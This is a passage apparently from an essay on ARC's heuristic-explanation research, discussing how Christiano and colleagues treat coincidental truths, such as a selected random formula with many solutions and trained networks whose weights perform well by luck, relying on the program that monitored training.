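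This answers DeDeo for truths that we should have expected anyway, but not for truths that look unlikely, some of which must be coincidences. If someone generates a million random formulas and picks the one with the most solutions, it will have far more than we would expect from (7/8)ᵐ, perhaps only because it was selected that way. A statement k bits long can single out one possibility among 2ᵏ, so Christiano and colleagues accept that a true statement of that length may keep an estimated probability as low as about 1 in 2ᵏ. They deny only that much larger coincidences occur.

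Training also searches through a vast number of possible weights, and it can favour weights that perform unusually well by luck. ARC accepts that the explanation of such a network may have to include the claim that its weights are lucky, and that the estimation procedure may be unable to check this claim. The procedure would then have to rely on the program that monitored the training.
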